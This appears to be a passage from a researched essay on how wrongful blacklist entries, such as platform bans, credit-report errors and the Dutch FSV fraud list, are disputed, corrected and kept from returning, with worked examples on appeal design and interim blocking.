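The 59 per cent figure is of little use to someone deciding whether to contest a ban, because more than two thirds of the disputes it is based on were about posts that platforms had left up, often hate speech that campaign groups had reported. The 35 per cent figure is more relevant, but a user is far more likely to get a default decision than a review.

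HateAid's results come from the opposite kind of complaint, in which the user wants something removed. Its success rate for internal complaints fell from 24 per cent in 2024 to 7.2 per cent in 2025, and at Instagram it fell from 33 per cent to zero. Hopeless complaints are a less convincing explanation here, because HateAid's lawyers selected only posts they considered very likely to be illegal. The platforms may have disagreed with the lawyers, however. HateAid also made only 134 complaints across five platforms and does not consider its results representative.

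The fall at Instagram also doesn't show that Meta became less willing to restore banned accounts. A platform that became more reluctant to remove content would reject more complaints like HateAid's but might grant more appeals from people whose posts it had taken down.

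## Why do disputed entries survive or come back?

At Discord, a bug kept accounts banned after reviewers had cleared them, even though the list, the reviewers and the accounts all belonged to one company. A correction has to reach more organisations when one makes an entry, several others hold copies and still others act on it. Every holder has to learn of the correction, apply it to the right record and avoid reloading the old version. If five organisations hold a copy and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing all this, the chance that all five do is only about 77 per cent.

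In the United States, lenders send details of their customers' debts and payments, usually every month, to the three big credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Each bureau keeps its own file on a borrower and sells reports to other lenders, landlords and employers. One bank's mistake can therefore appear in the bank's own records, in three credit files and in any number of reports already sold.

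Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, spent nearly a year trying to get a $240,000 student loan off her credit report. The debt was her ex-husband's, and it had lowered her credit score by about 85 points. Even the loan's account manager confirmed that she wasn't responsible for it, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by Daily Kos as *Credit bureaus are leaving more mistakes on frustrated consumers’ reports*. The bureaus still refused to remove the loan.

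### A credit dispute, step by step

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, passed in 1970, lets people dispute an item with the credit bureau or with the company that supplied it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, advises in *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* that fixing an error generally means contacting both.

Suppose Sheppard writes to a bureau, explains that the loan is her ex-husband's and encloses the paperwork. The bureau has five business days to notify the lender, which it does through e-OSCAR, a private system that the bureaus built. According to *What is an ACDV?*, a guide by the law firm Cento Law, the bureau fills in an electronic form with her personal details and its current information about the loan. It conveys her complaint through dispute codes, a short narrative, attached images or a combination.

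Her explanation may therefore reach the lender as little more than a code for "not mine". An employee there can compare the name and social security number on the form with the lender's records. If those records wrongly list Sheppard as a borrower, the details match and the employee confirms the debt. To find the mistake, the employee would have to check who signed the original loan agreement. Something like this may have happened to Sheppard. The account manager knew that she didn't owe the money, but perhaps nobody changed the record that the lender uses to answer disputes.

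Codes work well when the lender's records are right and only the bureau's copy is wrong, for example because the bureau has mixed up two people's files. They also let lenders handle many simple disputes quickly. They work much less well when the lender's own records are wrong. In *Automated Injustice* (c. 2009), the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center called the dispute process "a travesty of justice" because the bureaus' investigations were automated and perfunctory.

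In 2012, the CFPB criticised e-OSCAR for not forwarding the documents that people sent in, and the system's operators then added the feature, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB to Investigate Consumer Credit Disputes*. But a document such as a divorce settlement helps only if somebody at the lender reads it.

The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, plus up to 15 more if the consumer sends further relevant information in that time. If the lender doesn't reply or can't verify the debt, the bureau must delete or correct the item. So a deletion may mean only that the lender was slow, much as a default decision about a platform ban doesn't show that the ban was wrong.

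A lender that discovers its own mistake must correct it at every national bureau it reports to. Sichelman's *How to Resolve Issues in a Homebuyer's Credit Report* recommends starting with the lender for this reason. The lender generally has 30 days to respond, and according to Cento Law, the lender can use a separate e-OSCAR form to correct or delete an item without waiting for a bureau to ask. However, the Act generally lets consumers sue a lender over a poor investigation only if the dispute reached the lender through a bureau, so someone who writes only to the lender could lose that right.

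If the lender maintains that the debt is valid, the consumer can add a statement to the file giving their side. The debt stays on the file, and credit-scoring programs are unlikely to take the statement into account.

### How a deleted debt comes back

If the bureau deletes Sheppard's loan in June but nobody amends the lender's own records, the lender's July update will include the loan again. The bureau then has to recognise it as the item it deleted and block it. This is harder if the lender has sold the debt to a collection agency, which may report it under a new name and account number. Even if the block fails 2 per cent of the time, a debt reported every month has about a 22 per cent chance of returning within a year.

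The Act requires bureaus to have reasonable procedures to stop deleted items from reappearing. A bureau may put an item back only if the company that supplied it certifies that it is complete and accurate. The bureau must then notify the consumer in writing within five business days.

This exception is reasonable when a lender finds the signed loan agreement on day 35, since the debt was real and the entry was deleted only because the deadline had passed. But the company that certifies the item may be the one whose records were wrong, and the Act does not require it to produce new evidence, so a lender that sincerely believes its own mistaken record can certify it.

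In January 2025 the CFPB sued Experian for what it called "sham investigations", alleging that the bureau failed to remove errors or reinserted them. The National Consumer Law Center welcomed the case in *Experian Accused of Improperly Investigating Disputes, Threatening Consumers’ Access to Credit* and said that bureaus had conducted perfunctory investigations for decades. According to Fortune, the CFPB also alleges that Experian did not pass on all the relevant information consumers had sent. If so, a lender could have investigated carefully and still reached the wrong answer. These are allegations, not court findings.

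### The 2012 accuracy study

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran a national study in 2012 of how often credit reports are wrong. Study associates helped 1,001 randomly selected consumers look for possible errors in their reports from all three bureaus, and the FTC encouraged the consumers to dispute any that might affect their credit standing. FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit score, rescored the reports, and the FTC compared each report before and after the dispute.

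About 26 per cent of participants disputed a potentially important error, according to insideARM, a news site for the debt collection industry. One in five got a bureau to correct something. Five per cent had errors so serious that they could have led to worse loan or insurance terms, according to Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*.

A presentation on the Utah Legislature's website gives the same results as 97.8 per cent of credit reports being materially accurate. This is compatible with the 5 per cent figure, which counts people rather than reports. Five per cent of 1,001 people is about 50, and 2.2 per cent of roughly 3,000 reports is about 66, so a person with a serious error had it in an average of 1.3 of their three reports. Most of these people would have found nothing seriously wrong in at least one report, so checking a single bureau's file is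 a poor way to look for mistakes. Some errors may also have been in all three files, with only one bureau agreeing to fix them.

The study treated an item as an error if the bureau changed it after a dispute, so it missed mistakes that bureaus refused to correct and may have included accurate debts that lenders failed to verify in time. insideARM reports that in a follow-up, most of the people with unresolved disputes still believed at least one item was wrong. Some of them were presumably mistaken, but the study had no independent investigator to decide who was right.

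### Complaints and supervision since 2025

People whose disputes fail can complain to the CFPB. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. Most concern credit reporting. Goodwin Procter's *Credit Reporting* (2026), a law firm's review of the year, says that monthly credit reporting complaints rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025. The CFPB blames credit repair firms and social media influencers for much of the increase. The credit bureaus say that many complaints are illegitimate and that some repair firms charge customers to challenge accurate debts.

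Meanwhile, fewer complaints succeeded. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20 per cent of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1 per cent in 2025. By October 2025, TransUnion was providing relief about half as often as before. Equifax had no similar decline. It had signed a consent order with the CFPB in January 2025, agreeing to reform how it handled disputes and to accept continued oversight.

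A surge in baseless complaints could explain TransUnion's figures. If the number of complaints doubled and all the new ones were baseless, the relief rate would halve even if the company treated valid complaints as before. But the same doubling would only cut Experian's rate from 20 to 10 per cent. Complaints would have had to increase more than twentyfold to push it below 1 per cent. Experian seems more likely to have changed how it handled complaints or how it classified the results, which companies report to the CFPB themselves.

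The falls came as the CFPB was doing much less to police the bureaus. Russell Vought, a White House official, became its acting director in February 2025 and ordered staff to stop nearly all work. SAN's *Gutted Consumer Financial Protection Bureau leaves some without credit help*, citing a January 2026 report by Congress's auditors, says he closed supervisory examinations and ended enforcement cases. Goodwin Procter counts six dropped credit-reporting cases, though the CFPB kept its case against Experian. Lawsuits have delayed Vought's attempt to dismiss most of the staff. The President's economic advisers defend a smaller agency, arguing that the CFPB's rules and enforcement made credit more expensive.

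*The CFPB Has New Rules for You to Make Complaints* (Gerstner, 2026) reports that by September 2026, filing a complaint took more steps than before. The extra steps may discourage some mass filing, but a firm that submits thousands of complaints can automate them, while someone like Sheppard has to complete them by hand.

### The Dutch fraud list

From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax authority kept a list called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud signalling facility. The country's data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the list and counted about 542,000 entries on at least 244,000 people and some 30,000 business owners in its report *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021). More than a thousand of those listed were still children in 2021.

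Staff in three departments could add names, one at a time or by uploading a spreadsheet. They entered anonymous tips, police reports, tax returns that selection rules had picked out, and even town councils' requests for information about someone. About 1,500 entries concerned victims of fraud. An employee told the regulator that colleagues usually suspected a tip was untrue when it came in, but registered it anyway because they were recording only that they had received it.

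Staff who uploaded tax returns in bulk ticked the "fraud" box by default. One of them said that about 80 per cent of these taxpayers had been unable to prove the expenses they claimed, which didn't necessarily make them fraudsters. The staff assumed the tick would have no consequences, but elsewhere in the tax authority, being on the list could lead to closer checks and, in some cases, to automatic refusal of a payment plan or debt settlement.

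Suspicions often stayed in FSV after staff had disproved them, because two of the three departments generally didn't record the results of their investigations there. Users also couldn't permanently erase anything. "Deleting" an entry moved it to a hidden part of the database, and staff did this only about 4,000 times, mainly to tidy up duplicates and incomplete entries. Some entries dated from 2000, because FSV had absorbed an older system. The tax authority deleted everything from before 2014, more than half of the list, on the day it switched FSV off.

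By then, deleting someone from FSV would not have removed them from the many copies of its data or undone a decision based on a risk model's score. More than 5,000 employees had access to the list in 2019, until the tax authority cut the number to about 1,300 by changing the list's internal web address from "fsv" to "fsv2" and telling only those who needed it. Staff exported data an average of 3.4 times per working day, and the logs didn't record which entries they took. A data analyst with no access to FSV received spreadsheets of all the benefits department's entries from 2016 to 2020. FSV also supplied information to risk models, including three that looked for problems in VAT returns.

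Information also left the tax authority. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior finance minister, told parliament in a letter that the accounting firm PwC had found 536 disclosures in 18 mailboxes. Four of these emails contained exports covering 11,211 citizen numbers. The other 532 concerned 851 people and went to recipients such as local councils, the benefits agency UWV and the police.

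The tax authority's own later report, *Rapportage Meldpunt FSV-Gegevensdeling* (Belastingdienst, 2024), counts only 300 disclosures involving 510 people. Different definitions may partly explain the difference. According to a document from the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, staff had noted in an email's subject line in 262 cases that a request was registered in FSV. The recipients said they had found no consequences for the people named, and the tax authority asked them to delete the information. Nobody could search for information that staff had shared by telephone.

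People on the FSV list generally didn't know they were on it. Letters asking them for more information didn't mention the list, and the regulator found that even a formal request for their data would not have revealed the entry. The tax authority began writing to them after the press exposed the list in 2020. By April 2022 about 200,000 people had received a letter, but only about half had learned why they were listed, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022). For many entries, nobody could reconstruct the reason.

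In 2023 the tax authority opened a hotline for people who suspected that it had shared their entry. It received 506 reports and found no sharing of FSV data among those it investigated. But the authority said tax and privacy law prevented it from asking other organisations whether they were using the data, even with the person's permission. Each person had to send their own request to every organisation they suspected, though the hotline helped with the forms.

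The regulator fined the tax authority €3.7 million. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022), a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website, attributes the largest part, €1 million, to the lack of a legal basis for the list, €750,000 to incorrect and obsolete information, and €250,000 to excessive storage. The tax authority did not appeal, according to PrivacyWeb's *Belastingdienst deelde honderden keren FSV-informatie met derden*. It was still under intensified supervision in March 2026, when the regulator sent a reassessment of how the tax authority manages privacy, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026).

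### Cleared by the police but not by Google

Sometimes an organisation keeps an entry because it doesn't consider somebody else's decision binding. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* recounts a 2022 New York Times report on two fathers who, in separate cases, lost their Google accounts after photographing their toddlers' genitals for medical reasons.

One of them, a Californian identified only as Mark, took the pictures for his son's doctor. Gizmodo reports that Google disabled his account two days later for "harmful content" that might be illegal, and rejected his appeal. Google also reported him to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which alerted the police. About ten months later he learned that the police had investigated him. They concluded that "no crime occurred", according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe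 into innocent father*, but his account stayed closed. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, and his phone plan. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, says that investigators cleared the other father too, and that neither man got his account back.

The police had obtained search warrants for Mark's Google data and found no crime, which was a strong reason for Google to reopen his appeal. Google didn't have to reach the same conclusion, because it can prohibit legal images on its service, and because the police may close a case simply for lack of evidence.

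PiunikaWeb also describes a wave of similar complaints on Reddit in 2026. One freelancer says he lost his account after backing up 6,000 photographs of his niece and nephews, and got it back within 24 hours of a second appeal. He had asked for a human specialist and pointed to videos that supported his explanation. If the story is true, a second review with new evidence corrected a mistake the first appeal had missed.

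### Getting a correction to every copy

Under Article 19 of the EU's GDPR, an organisation that corrects a record must notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also name those recipients if the person the record describes asks. American credit law requires a bureau to report a deletion only if the consumer requests it, and only to people the consumer names who received a report in the past six months, or two years for a job application.

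A duty to notify recipients works only if there is a record of who received the data. The Dutch tax authority had no such record for FSV, so investigators had to search old mailboxes. Notice also can't undo what a recipient has already done. Telling a car dealer that the terrorist alert it received about Sergio Ramirez was wrong would not have made the dealer reconsider the sale unless someone also asked it to.

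If every user consults a single master list each time instead of keeping a copy, fewer notices are needed and a deletion takes effect for everyone almost at once. Many email blocklists work roughly like this, because mail servers store the result of each lookup only briefly. The drawbacks are that a mistake also reaches everyone at once, nobody can check the list during an outage, and its operator can see every lookup. A central list also doesn't stop people from making copies, as the FSV spreadsheets show.

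Where users must hold copies, the updates have to include deletions. Suppose a list operator sends shops a file of new entries every night. If the operator removes a man on Tuesday, he won't appear in Tuesday's file, and every shop will keep his entry. The operator could send the complete list each time, or send an instruction to delete his entry. A shop whose computer was off on Tuesday might miss that instruction, so the operator should number the updates to reveal any gaps. A safer method is to make each copied entry expire after, say, a week unless the master list renews it. A shop that missed an update would then lose some valid entries for a while, instead of keeping a wrong one indefinitely.

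None of this prevents someone from adding the same entry again. To prevent that, the operator needs a rule against relisting a person on evidence that a reviewer has already rejected. The US government made a similar promise when it said it would not relist Yonas Fikre on the information it already had. The rule should cover only the incident that was reviewed, so that if a man is cleared of one theft and later steals something, the shop can report the new theft. A second statement from the same witness about the first theft shouldn't count as new evidence, and neither should a lender's certificate that repeats its earlier answer.

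### Why keep any trace of a removed entry?

Erasing every trace of a disputed entry can allow it to come back, because an operator that keeps no record of a rejected accusation can't recognise it when it arrives again. A credit bureau, for example, has to keep a record of which debt it deleted to block it if it is reported again the following month.

Old records also help establish what went wrong. The Dutch regulator could analyse all of FSV only because it obtained a backup made before the tax authority deleted half the entries. Without those entries, it would have been harder to tell people they had been listed or to find out who had received their data. A credit bureau also needs a record of past disputes to recognise a credit repair firm that keeps submitting the same baseless dispute.

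The tax authority also kept old entries because several weak suspicions might add up to a strong one. When an employee entered a new tip about someone, FSV displayed how many times that person was already on the list. According to an internal assessment, one tip counted for nothing, but two could justify an investigation.

Counting tips has some logic. Suppose 1 per cent of taxpayers cheat, and a tip raises the probability that someone is cheating to 10 per cent. A second tip of the same quality from an independent source would raise it to about 55 per cent. But if both tips came from the same neighbour, or the second was a copy of the first, the probability would still be 10 per cent. It would also be about 10 per cent if investigators had already disproved the first tip. FSV's counter included disproved tips, so it could make an innocent person look more suspicious each time somebody accused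 them.

An operator can avoid this by storing removed entries where neither the matching software nor the staff who assess new cases can access them. It can also keep very little of each entry. To block a repeat of the pharmacy's false report about Martin Hale, for example, Facewatch would need to keep the report's reference number and a note that a reviewer had rejected it, but not his face.

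## How should a clearing procedure be designed?

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes five ways a challenge to a blacklist entry can fail: people don't know why a decision went against them, can't get the evidence behind it, have nowhere to take a complaint, face a reviewer with no clear standard, or win and nothing changes. Camille Hanson lost her accounts and never learned which post was the reason. Saadiq Long could not find out what "training" he had supposedly taken part in. Discord's reviewers cleared thousands of users, who nevertheless stayed banned. Fixing one of these failures does little for someone who then runs into the next.

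### The Internet Watch Foundation's appeal route

The IWF's procedure has most of the necessary parts. Besides its hashes, the charity keeps a list of web addresses that internet providers use to block pages showing child sexual abuse. IWF's *URL List Policy and Blocking Good Practice* recommends that anyone who tries to open a blocked page should see a notice that names the IWF, gives the reason for the block and links to the appeal process. IWF's *URL List Policies, Procedures and Processes* allows appeals from the publisher, the hosting company, a potential victim or an ordinary user who thinks the content is legal.

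IWF's *Complaints* sets out three stages. An appellant who loses at one can go on to the next.

| Stage | Who decides | Published time limit |
|---|---|---|
| First | A senior member of the hotline who took no part in the original decision | None |
| Second | The relevant police agency | None |
| Third | An appeal tribunal | About 40 days for written arguments, then two months for a decision with reasons |

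Under the IWF's *Content assessment appeal process*, a flow chart, a director does the first review if the hotline's manager or deputy took part in the original decision. The last appeal, which may be written or oral, goes to an independent inspector. When an appeal against a blocked address succeeds, the IWF removes the address and tells the companies that hold copies of the list to update them.

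Each stage takes the case further from the person who made the entry. The IWF follows the police agency's decision even if its own staff disagree, and it reports every resulting reversal to its board. Board members don't judge the images themselves, because they aren't trained to. The main gap is that time limits apply only to the last stage, which presumably few appellants reach. The published steps also don't include a search for other pages that the same misjudgement might have put on the list.

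### How much procedure is enough?

Every safeguard takes time and money. American courts use a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the government owes people. A state agency had concluded that Eldridge, who received disability benefits, was no longer disabled. It gave him its reasons and let him reply in writing, but he wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court weighed what he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much an earlier hearing would reduce it, and the burden on the government. It decided that a hearing after the payments stopped was enough.

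The Court reasoned that people who eventually won received back pay, and that doctors' reports could settle most cases. Justice Brennan dissented, pointing out that after the payments stopped, Eldridge's family lost their home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed.

The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. Eldridge's supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6 per cent, which covered only people who had lost a first reconsideration and appealed again. Among all denials of benefits, the rate was 12.2 per cent, or 3.3 per cent excluding cases that officials had already corrected at the first reconsideration, which typically took two months. The Court treated none of these figures as decisive, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal.

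The first factor often weighs more heavily for blacklists than it did for Eldridge, because back pay can't make up for harms such as a missed visit to a sick parent. The value of a hearing depends on the dispute. Two photographs may be enough to show that a shop has confused Martin Hale with somebody else, but the accusation that he stole razor blades rests partly on the pharmacy manager's word, so a reviewer should question her. The Court drew a similar distinction between medical questions and questions that depend on a witness's credibility.

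A private operator isn't bound by the test but can still use it. Suppose a phone call to the shop costs £8 in staff time and prevents a wrong result in one case in 50, and each wrong result costs the listed person £1,000. The call then prevents £20 of harm on average, so it is worth making. Citron's criticism of the test implies that the operator should also count the harm to everyone else affected by the same fault.

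Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, classify procedures in two ways. A contestation rule fixes details such as deadlines in advance, while a contestation standard says only that people may contest a decision and leaves the details for later. Procedures also differ in whether they establish grounds on which a challenge can succeed, as *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) explains. Procedures from earlier sections roughly fit the four combinations:

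| | No grounds specified | Grounds specified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | GDPR Article 22: people may contest certain automated decisions | US aviation law: a "timely and fair process" for people wrongly treated as a threat |
| Rule | Some email blocklists: the operator deletes any address on request | US credit law: a bureau has 30 days to investigate and must delete what it can't verify |

Most blacklists need both rules and standards. Rules should govern notice and deadlines, because an operator may benefit from vagueness and delay. The grounds for clearing someone should include a false label, an outdated entry and a wrong match. Reviewers need a standard for weighing evidence, since nobody can list every possible excuse or document in advance. With rules alone, an operator can comply without properly investigating, as lenders do when they meet the deadline for credit disputes by checking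 a disputed debt against their own faulty records.

### Notice, reasons and evidence

Maintainers should normally notify people as soon as they add them to a blacklist. A platform can do this by email, but a shop often has only an image of the person's face and can't give notice until the system first alerts staff that the person has returned. A guard could then hand over a card with a reference number, the alleged offence and an address for complaints. The card costs almost nothing, though guards may not want a longer conversation with someone they believe is a thief.

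The operator has a better reason to stay silent when notice would warn a dangerous person, which is what the argument over the terrorist watchlist is about. It can still often tell people part of why they were listed. Lewis and Sergeant recommend that email blocklists publish a record of why they listed an address, but allow them to conceal their spam traps, the addresses they use to catch spammers. A shop could similarly describe the alleged theft without naming the witness. Where even partial disclosure is too risky, the people listed can't appeal, so the operator should re-examine their entries at fixed intervals and let an outsider see the whole file.

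Reasons are of limited use without evidence. Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. In the finished cases, people with at least some access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without access succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. The coding may also have widened the difference. Borderline cases counted as having access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims, and people with strong cases are more likely to be able to do so.

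Stewart also proposes letting people change the information a system uses to see whether the result changes. Sergio Ramirez could have asked TransUnion to add his date of birth and checked whether the terrorist alert disappeared. The test would not help Hale, whom the software recognised correctly. With facial recognition, it would also let a real shoplifter learn which disguise defeats the cameras, so a reviewer should run the test on the person's behalf.

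*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator should have to justify the decision, rather than the person having to disprove it. Some guilty people will go free because evidence gets lost, but the operator decides what to keep. It should save the evidence until the time for appealing has passed, unlike the Cardiff shop that told Byron Long its footage would be gone in three days. An operator that can't produce any evidence should remove the entry and record the allegation as "not proved", rather than as false.

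### Filing a complaint

Starting a review should require much less evidence than winning one. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) suggests that evidence should trigger a review if it shows a serious possibility of error. A bank statement showing a payment to the right shop on the right day would be enough, even though it doesn't prove what was in the customer's trolley. The reviewer can then ask the shop for the till record, which the customer can't get.

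People on a blacklist must be able to request removal through a channel that the blacklist doesn't block. Lewis and Sergeant tell operators of email blacklists not to use their own list to reject removal requests, since the people who need to write are the ones on it. A platform makes the same mistake if users have to log in to a banned account to appeal.

An easy complaint form attracts more hopeless complaints, and somebody has to read them. The operator can reasonably refuse to reopen a case when a second complaint adds nothing to the first. But it should not make the first complaint harder to file, because an innocent person with little time or poor English may give up before a determined offender does.

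### A reviewer who can find out more

The reviewer should be someone who did not make the entry and has the authority to change it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends that companies set up a separate appeal unit, with an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it. A small chain of shops couldn't afford its own unit, but all the shops that share a list could pay for one together.

A new reviewer needs more than independence and the old file; they also need new information. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) studied appeals from sellers on a large online marketplace, where a second reviewer re-examines appeals that the first has rejected. The second reviewers often reached a different result because they had checked something the first had not, such as whether an invoice was genuine, rather than because they reasoned better. Overturned cases involved, on average,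 more than twice as many checks as upheld ones. This may simply be because complicated cases need more checking, but the finding fits the Michigan evidence that new information makes review useful.

An outside reviewer may know less about the subject than the maintainer. This is a serious objection for illegal images, so the IWF has an experienced colleague look first and outsiders later. It matters much less in a shoplifting dispute, where the reviewer mostly needs to compare a receipt with the till record.

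### Deadlines and staff

Lewis and Sergeant want email blocklist operators to answer removal requests within two days, and never later than seven unless they have already told the person that further discussion is pointless. A shop may need longer to find its footage, and a security agency may need even longer to consult other agencies, but both need a deadline and a consequence for missing it. A shop that misses its deadline could suspend the entry. Suspending an entry on a terrorist watchlist would be reckless, so an overdue case there should go to a named senior official.

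Deadlines also tempt an overworked team to approve whatever the software decided. Suppose a platform receives 400 appeals a week and each takes 20 minutes to review. Five reviewers with 30 productive hours each can handle 450, so they can keep up. But if one is ill, or more careful checking raises the average to 25 minutes, capacity drops to 360 and the queue grows by 40 a week.

Suppose a fault like Discord's wrongly bans 8,200 accounts, and every user appeals. The team would need about 18 weeks to review these appeals if it did nothing else. If the usual 400 appeals a week kept arriving and the reviewers dealt with those first, they could review only 50 of the others each week, and the last user would wait more than three years. The operator therefore has to be able to reverse decisions in batches, because hiring a few more people wouldn't solve this.

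### Should the block stay in force during the review?

Keeping a block in place during an appeal may harm an innocent person, and lifting it may release somebody who belongs on the list. Let *p* be the probability that the entry is right, *W* the cost of wrongly blocking someone until the decision, and *R* the cost of wrongly releasing someone for the same period. Keeping the block does harm only if the entry is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Lifting it does harm only if the entry is right, at an expected cost of *pR*. The operator should therefore keep the block only if

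(1 − *p*)*W* < *pR*, which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*W* + *R*).

Suppose a shop takes two weeks to review a ban. In that time, the ban would cost an innocent customer £60 in embarrassment and longer shopping trips, while a real thief who came back would steal £20 worth of goods on average. The threshold is 60/(60 + 20), so the shop should keep the ban during the review only if it is more than 75 per cent sure the entry is correct.

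A complaint is some evidence that the entry is wrong. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 entries on a shop's list are right. If 5 per cent of the guilty and 40 per cent of the innocent complain, the shop will receive 45 complaints from guilty people and 40 from innocent people. A disputed entry is then only 53 per cent likely to be right, so the shop should lift the ban while it investigates.

This would change if thieves learned that complaining gets them back in. If 40 per cent of them complained too, the shop would learn nothing from a complaint, and a disputed entry would be 90 per cent likely to be right, like any other. The shop should then keep the ban unless the customer offers evidence a thief would find hard to supply, such as a receipt.

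For a flight ban, suppose a two-month review costs an innocent traveller £10,000 in lost work and missed family events. Suppose also that 1 in 10,000 correctly listed people would attack a flight during that time if they could board, and that an attack would cost £1 billion. The expected cost of releasing a correctly listed person is then £100,000, so the government should keep the ban during the review if the chance that the entry is correct is above about 9 per cent, even if it thinks the entry is probably wrong.

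That conclusion depends on what share of correctly listed people would attack, which nobody knows. If only one in a million would, the cost of a wrongful release falls to £1,000 and the threshold rises to 91 per cent. A search that prevented 99 attacks in 100 would have the same effect, ignoring the inconvenience of the search. So the best interim measure may be to let the traveller fly after a thorough search. Platforms can also use partial restrictions. Discord meant to pause only uploads, and Google could have hidden the photographs that Mark took for his son's doctor and left his email working.

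A shop loses the stolen goods, but a wrongful ban harms the innocent customer, so a shop that chooses its own figures will probably set *W* too low. A regulator could set them instead. Someone who thinks it is worse to punish the innocent than to release the guilty can give *W* extra weight. Doubling it in the shop example would raise the threshold from 75 to 86 per cent.

A longer review usually increases both harms. If they grow in proportion, the threshold stays the same but the expected harm increases, so the interim rule doesn't replace a deadline. Sometimes the harm to an innocent person grows faster because their savings run out. In Eldridge's case, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the length of a wrongful deprivation matters, and people in Eldridge's position waited more than a year for a decision after a hearing.

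The IWF's interim rule takes account of serious harm from blocking, but not of strong evidence that the assessment was wrong. Under the rule, the IWF temporarily removes a disputed address if listing it has created, or is likely to create, a significant risk, such as serious problems for internet users.

### Finishing the correction

The operator should tell the person in writing what was wrong, what it has changed, which organisations had a copy and where to appeal next. If the person loses, the operator should answer each substantial point they raised. A frank letter might help somebody sue the operator, but a vague one like the US government's redress letter leaves an innocent person unable to tell whether the problem is over.

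The right correction depends on the mistake. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner gives the example of a shop that uses facial recognition to spot previously violent customers. If the shop put the wrong person on the list, it must delete that person's data. If the software confused an innocent customer with somebody on the list, the shop could replace a poor photograph in the listed person's entry, or add a note about past false matches for staff to see at the next alert.

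The note would suit a company like Facewatch, because it would alert staff to the resemblance without storing the innocent person's face. Staff would still have to work out which of the two people had walked in, so the innocent customer may be delayed again.

The case should stay open until every organisation with a copy has confirmed the correction. One slow shop could delay this for weeks, so the operator should tell the person the decision at once and write again once every copy has been corrected.

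When a complaint succeeds, the operator should also look for other errors. The Privacy Commissioner suggests that after a misidentification, a shop should consider checking its match threshold, photographs and how staff respond to alerts. If an entry was wrong, the operator can check other entries that came from the same informant, software version or rule. The search should include people who have already lost an appeal.

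If the search finds 8,200 suspect bans, the five reviewers could investigate a random 300 of them in 100 hours, about two thirds of a normal week's work. If all 300 were mistakes, the operator could reasonably conclude that no more than about 1 per cent of the batch, or 82 accounts, deserved the ban, and restore all 8,200 together. Discord would not have needed even the sample, because reviewers had already cleared the accounts.

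Restoring 82 spammers to help 8,118 innocent users is an easy choice. The choice is much harder if the 82 share child abuse images, and the operator might hold back any account with other evidence against it before restoring the rest.

### When can software clear an entry by itself?

Automatic clearing is safest when a mistaken release does little harm, the software would quickly detect another offence, and the operator can limit repeated requests. Email blocklists often meet all these conditions. Lewis and Sergeant add that removing addresses without asking questions prevents many small disputes from becoming big ones. A shop's list doesn't meet all the conditions, because the software would not quickly detect another offence.

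Software can also handle some harder cases if it isn't forced to decide without enough evidence. Du and colleagues used a language model to build a system that can grant a seller's appeal, reject it or request more information. The system has to link each conclusion to a check and to the evidence for that check, so it can't accept an invoice as genuine just because it looks plausible. In tests on past cases, the language model alone agreed with the human reviewers 70.8 per cent of the time. Letting it request missing information raised this to 87.5 per cent, and the full system, which also drew on how reviewers had resolved earlier cases, reached 95.8 per cent.

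The system's decision matched the human reviewer's in 132 of its first 136 live cases. The human reviewer also granted all 47 appeals that the system granted. In one of the four disagreements, the system rejected the appeal of a seller whom the human reinstated. In the other three, the system requested information, while the human, who had access to more internal tools, upheld the block.

These results suggest letting software grant some appeals and having people decide the rest, which would have cut the human caseload by about a third. Nobody would lose an appeal without a person looking at it. However, 47 correct approvals are compatible with an error rate of up to about 6 per cent, and the human reviewers may also have made mistakes. Sellers would also learn which documents the system accepts and forge them. The operator should have people recheck a random sample of the automatic approvals,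 and stop the system if they find a new trick.

### What to measure

Successful appeals can show that a platform wrongly removes too many posts, but not that its error rate is acceptable. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, treats them as a minimum count of wrongful removals. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, aims to get no more than 3 per cent wrong, and later reverses 47,000 of the removals. It has missed its target unless more than 36 per cent of those reversals were mistakes or favours. If it reverses only 10,000, it may have made few mistakes or rejected thousands of good appeals.

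The method works only if the platform sets its target in advance, which EU law doesn't require. The method also counts only reversals based on the original evidence. Danielle Horan had stolen nothing, but her reversal would not count if Facewatch relied on her bank record to clear her. An operator therefore also needs to investigate random samples of entries, as auditors do, to estimate how many mistakes nobody has appealed.

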